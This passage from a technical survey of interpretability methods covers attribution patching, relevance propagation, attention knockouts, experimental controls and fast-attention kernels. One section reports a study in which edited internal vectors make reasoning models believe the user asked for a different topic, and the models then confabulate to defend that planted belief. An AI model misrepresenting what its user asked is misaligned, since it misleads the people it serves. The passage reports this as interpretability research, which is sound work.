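where $a_j'$ are the new attention weights. A changed key requires summing over all the queries that can read it. In the example, this correction gives exactly the right change in the head output, because that output is linear in the weights. Errors can still arise in later layers. The correction costs less than two additional forward passes for all queries and keys together, and it accounted for most of the improvement on attention components in Pythia-12B.

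Gradient estimates can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the later layers' response is −0.90, so the true total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of this response by 11%, the estimated total is almost zero. This problem is especially likely when later layers erase a component's contribution, so self-repair can complicate gradient estimates as well as ablations.

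To reduce these errors, AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes a new estimate for each blocked layer, and averages the absolute values of these estimates. This technique, GradDrop, disrupts accidental cancellation because some of the estimates omit the opposing response. It requires one additional backward pass per layer. Among MLP neurons, cancellation between direct and indirect effects is consistent with two of the three most serious misses that GradDrop corrected. The direct effects of those two neurons were 5 and 12 times their total effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

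Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank components, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. This removes false positives but can't recover an important component ranked near the bottom, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on what they could have missed.

Relevance propagation has a similar problem with the softmax. This method divides the model's output score backwards through the layers until each input token has a share. One version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance at each attention layer equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through a linear approximation of the softmax. Another, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values.

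*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP, with and without bypassing the softmax, to leave-one-out scores in BERT. Each leave-one-out score is the change in the predicted class's logit when one token is masked. On short film comments, bypassing the softmax raised the average correlation with these scores from 0.22 to 0.52, mainly because of changes in the middle and later layers. On longer film reviews, the correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.26.

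AtP\* improved by recomputing the softmax, while relevance propagation improved by ignoring it. Both changes avoid a poor linear approximation, but only AtP\* keeps the effect of changed attention. CP-LRP assigns a token no relevance for attracting attention, so an attention sink with a value near zero would receive almost no relevance from the heads that attend to it, even if masking it would change their outputs a lot. The higher correlation shows that ignoring the effect of changed attention was better than estimating it badly, at least on the short comments.

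The ranking of the two methods also depends on the test. When You and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP (0.83) separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than CP-LRP (0.79) on the short comments. The leave-one-out scores are imperfect too, because masking a token boosts the others.

AttnLRP's equal split also makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For the product 2 × 3 × 4, multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one of the three inputs to zero lowers the result by 24. In two small networks that computed identical functions in different orders, the correlation between AttnLRP's scores was only 0.79.

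### Connections that matter only in some states

A knockout tests whether the model needs a connection given everything else in that run. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) gives an example of how the result can change. Reasoning models were asked to write a haiku on one topic while an edit to their internal vectors made them act as though the user had requested another. Without a warning in the prompt, 99% of the poems from four models were about the planted topic.

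For the attention test, the prompt named the true topic in a part that the edit did not touch. Ou masked attention to that topic in two models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, using eight pairs of topics and three samples each. In normal runs, this stopped both models from writing about the requested topic in 100% of cases. Masking random tokens with the same total attention left the topic intact in 100% of cases, so the loss depended on which tokens were masked, not just on how much attention was redistributed. After the false belief had been planted, every poem was still about the planted topic when the true one was masked.

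After the edit, the 7-billion-parameter model's attention to the true topic was two to three times its normal level. A researcher who saw only the attention pattern might conclude that the model was considering the request carefully. Running the knockout only on the edited model could instead lead them to conclude that this attention never mattered.

The null result doesn't rule out a small effect of attention to the true topic. The poems were already about the planted topic before the knockout, so scoring only the final topic could miss a slight increase in the true topic's probability. When Ou added warnings to the prompt, some poems mentioned both topics, which suggests that information about the true topic could still influence the poem. Measuring the logits of both topics before and after the knockout would be a more sensitive test.

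The result also depended on which positions could no longer attend to the topic. The figures above come from masking the topic for every position. Masking it only for the last few positions of the prompt ruined 92% of normal runs in the smaller model but 25% in the larger one. These positions accounted for only about 6% to 8% of the total attention to the topic in both models, so the amount of attention was a poor guide to its effect.

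In a related test on the indirect object task, Ou planted a different name. The Name Mover heads still attended to the name in the prompt at 100% to 120% of the normal level, but they wrote the planted name. The attention pattern looked normal because the edit had changed the content the heads moved.

Training can also make a connection appear unused by strengthening a competing one. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the name. One fine-tuned version did so on 66.9% of 320 questions. Each option's score comes from a marker token. Masking attention from each marker to its option's name in four middle layers lowered the rate to 16.2% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary questions.

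Khan and colleagues conclude that models trained with scrambled names still read the name, but that the description normally outweighs it. One such model followed the name on only 11.2% of the questions, which by itself suggests that it had stopped reading names. But when the descriptions were masked, models trained this way followed the name on 56% to 58% of questions. Masking also boosts attention to whatever remains, including the name, so the higher percentages probably overstate the name's influence in an unedited run.

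### Checks on the edit and its controls

The most basic check is to measure attention to the target before and after the edit, in the heads and at the positions where the edit is supposed to work. The function-word study discussed earlier did this only at a distance of five tokens. For a null result, the change also has to be large enough to test the claim. Khan and colleagues removed a direction that encoded the option's name and saw no effect, but their edit was weaker than a random one, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the direction.

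A control should receive about as much attention as the target. A randomly chosen token may receive so little that masking it hardly changes the other attention weights, so an unchanged output proves little. Ou's control matches the total attention of the masked tokens. Wu and Summa compare the top sink with a random token without matching attention, so they can't separate the effect of the sink's content or role from the effect of how much attention is redistributed.

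The control should also act in the same layers, so control heads should come from the same layers as the heads under study, since the same edit can have very different effects at different depths. Khan and colleagues masked attention from the same markers to the question, the text or the other options, and found no effect. In their robot policies, Shi and colleagues similarly cut pathways that should not matter. Such cuts help rule out the possibility that masking anything breaks the model, but they don't test for renormalisation if those pathways carry little attention.

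Attention alone is not enough to identify which heads to edit. In Khan and colleagues' study, attention to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the causal effect across layers, but only 0.01 across heads. The largest effect of any single head was 8.8 percentage points, so choosing a few heads with high attention could easily have missed most of the mechanism.

They chose the layers and heads to study using two kinds of question, then tested them on two other kinds. On the new kinds, the knockout lowered the rate of following the name from 75.0% to 19.4%. When a study reports the best of many settings, a lucky choice of layer can inflate the result, and testing on separate data prevents this. They also wrote down numerical predictions before each experiment. Of the 12 predictions they could score, 9 failed, including the expectation that the model would read names in the first third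 of its layers.

### Checks on the code and the variation between runs

Patching a run with its own stored values should change nothing, and Khan and colleagues found a difference of exactly 0.0. A non-zero difference can mean that the code patched the wrong position, or inserted a rotated key where an unrotated one was needed. But a hook that never runs also gives a difference of zero, so a second test should force a known change. For example, copying the entire residual stream from another run after the last layer should make the output match that run's output.

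The formulas from earlier sections provide further tests:

- Adding the same number to every permitted score for a query should leave its output unchanged.
- Zeroing a value vector should give the same layer output as zeroing that token's whole column of attention weights.
- Score masking should leave the permitted weights summing to 1, while weight zeroing should reduce the sum by exactly the amount removed.

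Limited computer precision causes small numerical differences, so researchers should measure these before interpreting small effects. They should also measure how much the behaviour varies between trained models. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned Laya with four random seeds and found that the rate of following the name ranged from 47.8% to 58.8%. A difference of a few percentage points between two checkpoints could therefore come from the seed alone. This spread doesn't make a before-and-after comparison on one fixed model equally uncertain, but it does limit how far the result generalises to other training runs.

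Correlated samples provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ou drew three poems for each combination of model and topic pair, but the results within a combination were about 99% correlated. The 96 poems in each condition therefore behaved more like 32 independent observations, and Ou calculated the confidence intervals from those 32 groups.

### What fast attention code allows

Storing the full attention pattern uses a lot of memory. For 32 heads and 8,192 tokens, the weights in one layer take about 4.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid this by processing the keys and values in small blocks. For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far, $m$, a running sum of exponentials, $\ell$, and a running sum of weighted values, $u$. After reading a block $B$, it updates them:

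$$m' = \max\big(m,\ \max_{j \in B} s_j\big), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad u' = e^{m-m'}u + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j - m'}v_j$$

After the last block, the head output is $u/\ell$. The kernel can easily add a bias or mask to each score as it computes $s_j$. But each attention weight also depends on the final $\ell$, and by the time the kernel has computed that, it has discarded the scores from earlier blocks. A hook therefore never has a complete table of weights to read or change.

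| Edit | With a fast kernel |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys or values | Change them before calling the kernel |
| Score bias or mask | Possible if the kernel accepts one |
| Head output | Change it after the kernel returns |
| Zeroing or rescaling chosen weights | Needs additional calculations or custom code |
| Replacing or freezing the whole pattern | Needs explicit weights |

Weight zeroing is still possible with two calls if the kernel also returns the normaliser (the sum of the exponentiated scores). The researcher computes the output with the token masked, then multiplies it by the ratio of the masked normaliser to the full one. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 0, 2 and −1, masking token 1 gives an output of 1.19 and reduces the normaliser from 11.11 to 3.72. The corrected output is 1.19 × 3.72/11.11 = 0.40, the same as for weight zeroing. The researcher can also read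 a token's weight without storing the table by running the kernel with a value of 1 for that token and 0 for all others, which makes the output equal to the weight.

If a researcher attaches an attention-weight edit to code that a fast kernel bypasses, the edited and unedited runs will be identical, which could be mistaken for a null result. PyTorch's standard attention function accepts a mask that it adds to the scores, but it returns only the head outputs. PyTorch's FlexAttention interface lets users change each score with their own function. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a slower "eager" implementation that computes the weights explicitly. The pattern hooks in TransformerLens also require the model to compute the pattern.

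Switching to slower, eager attention code can itself change a model's output slightly, so researchers should compare the two versions before making any edit. Khan and colleagues ran both versions on 48 inputs. The logits differed by at most 0.00006, and the chosen answers were identical. All 48 answers also matched those of the ordinary Laya system, which runs at lower numerical precision.
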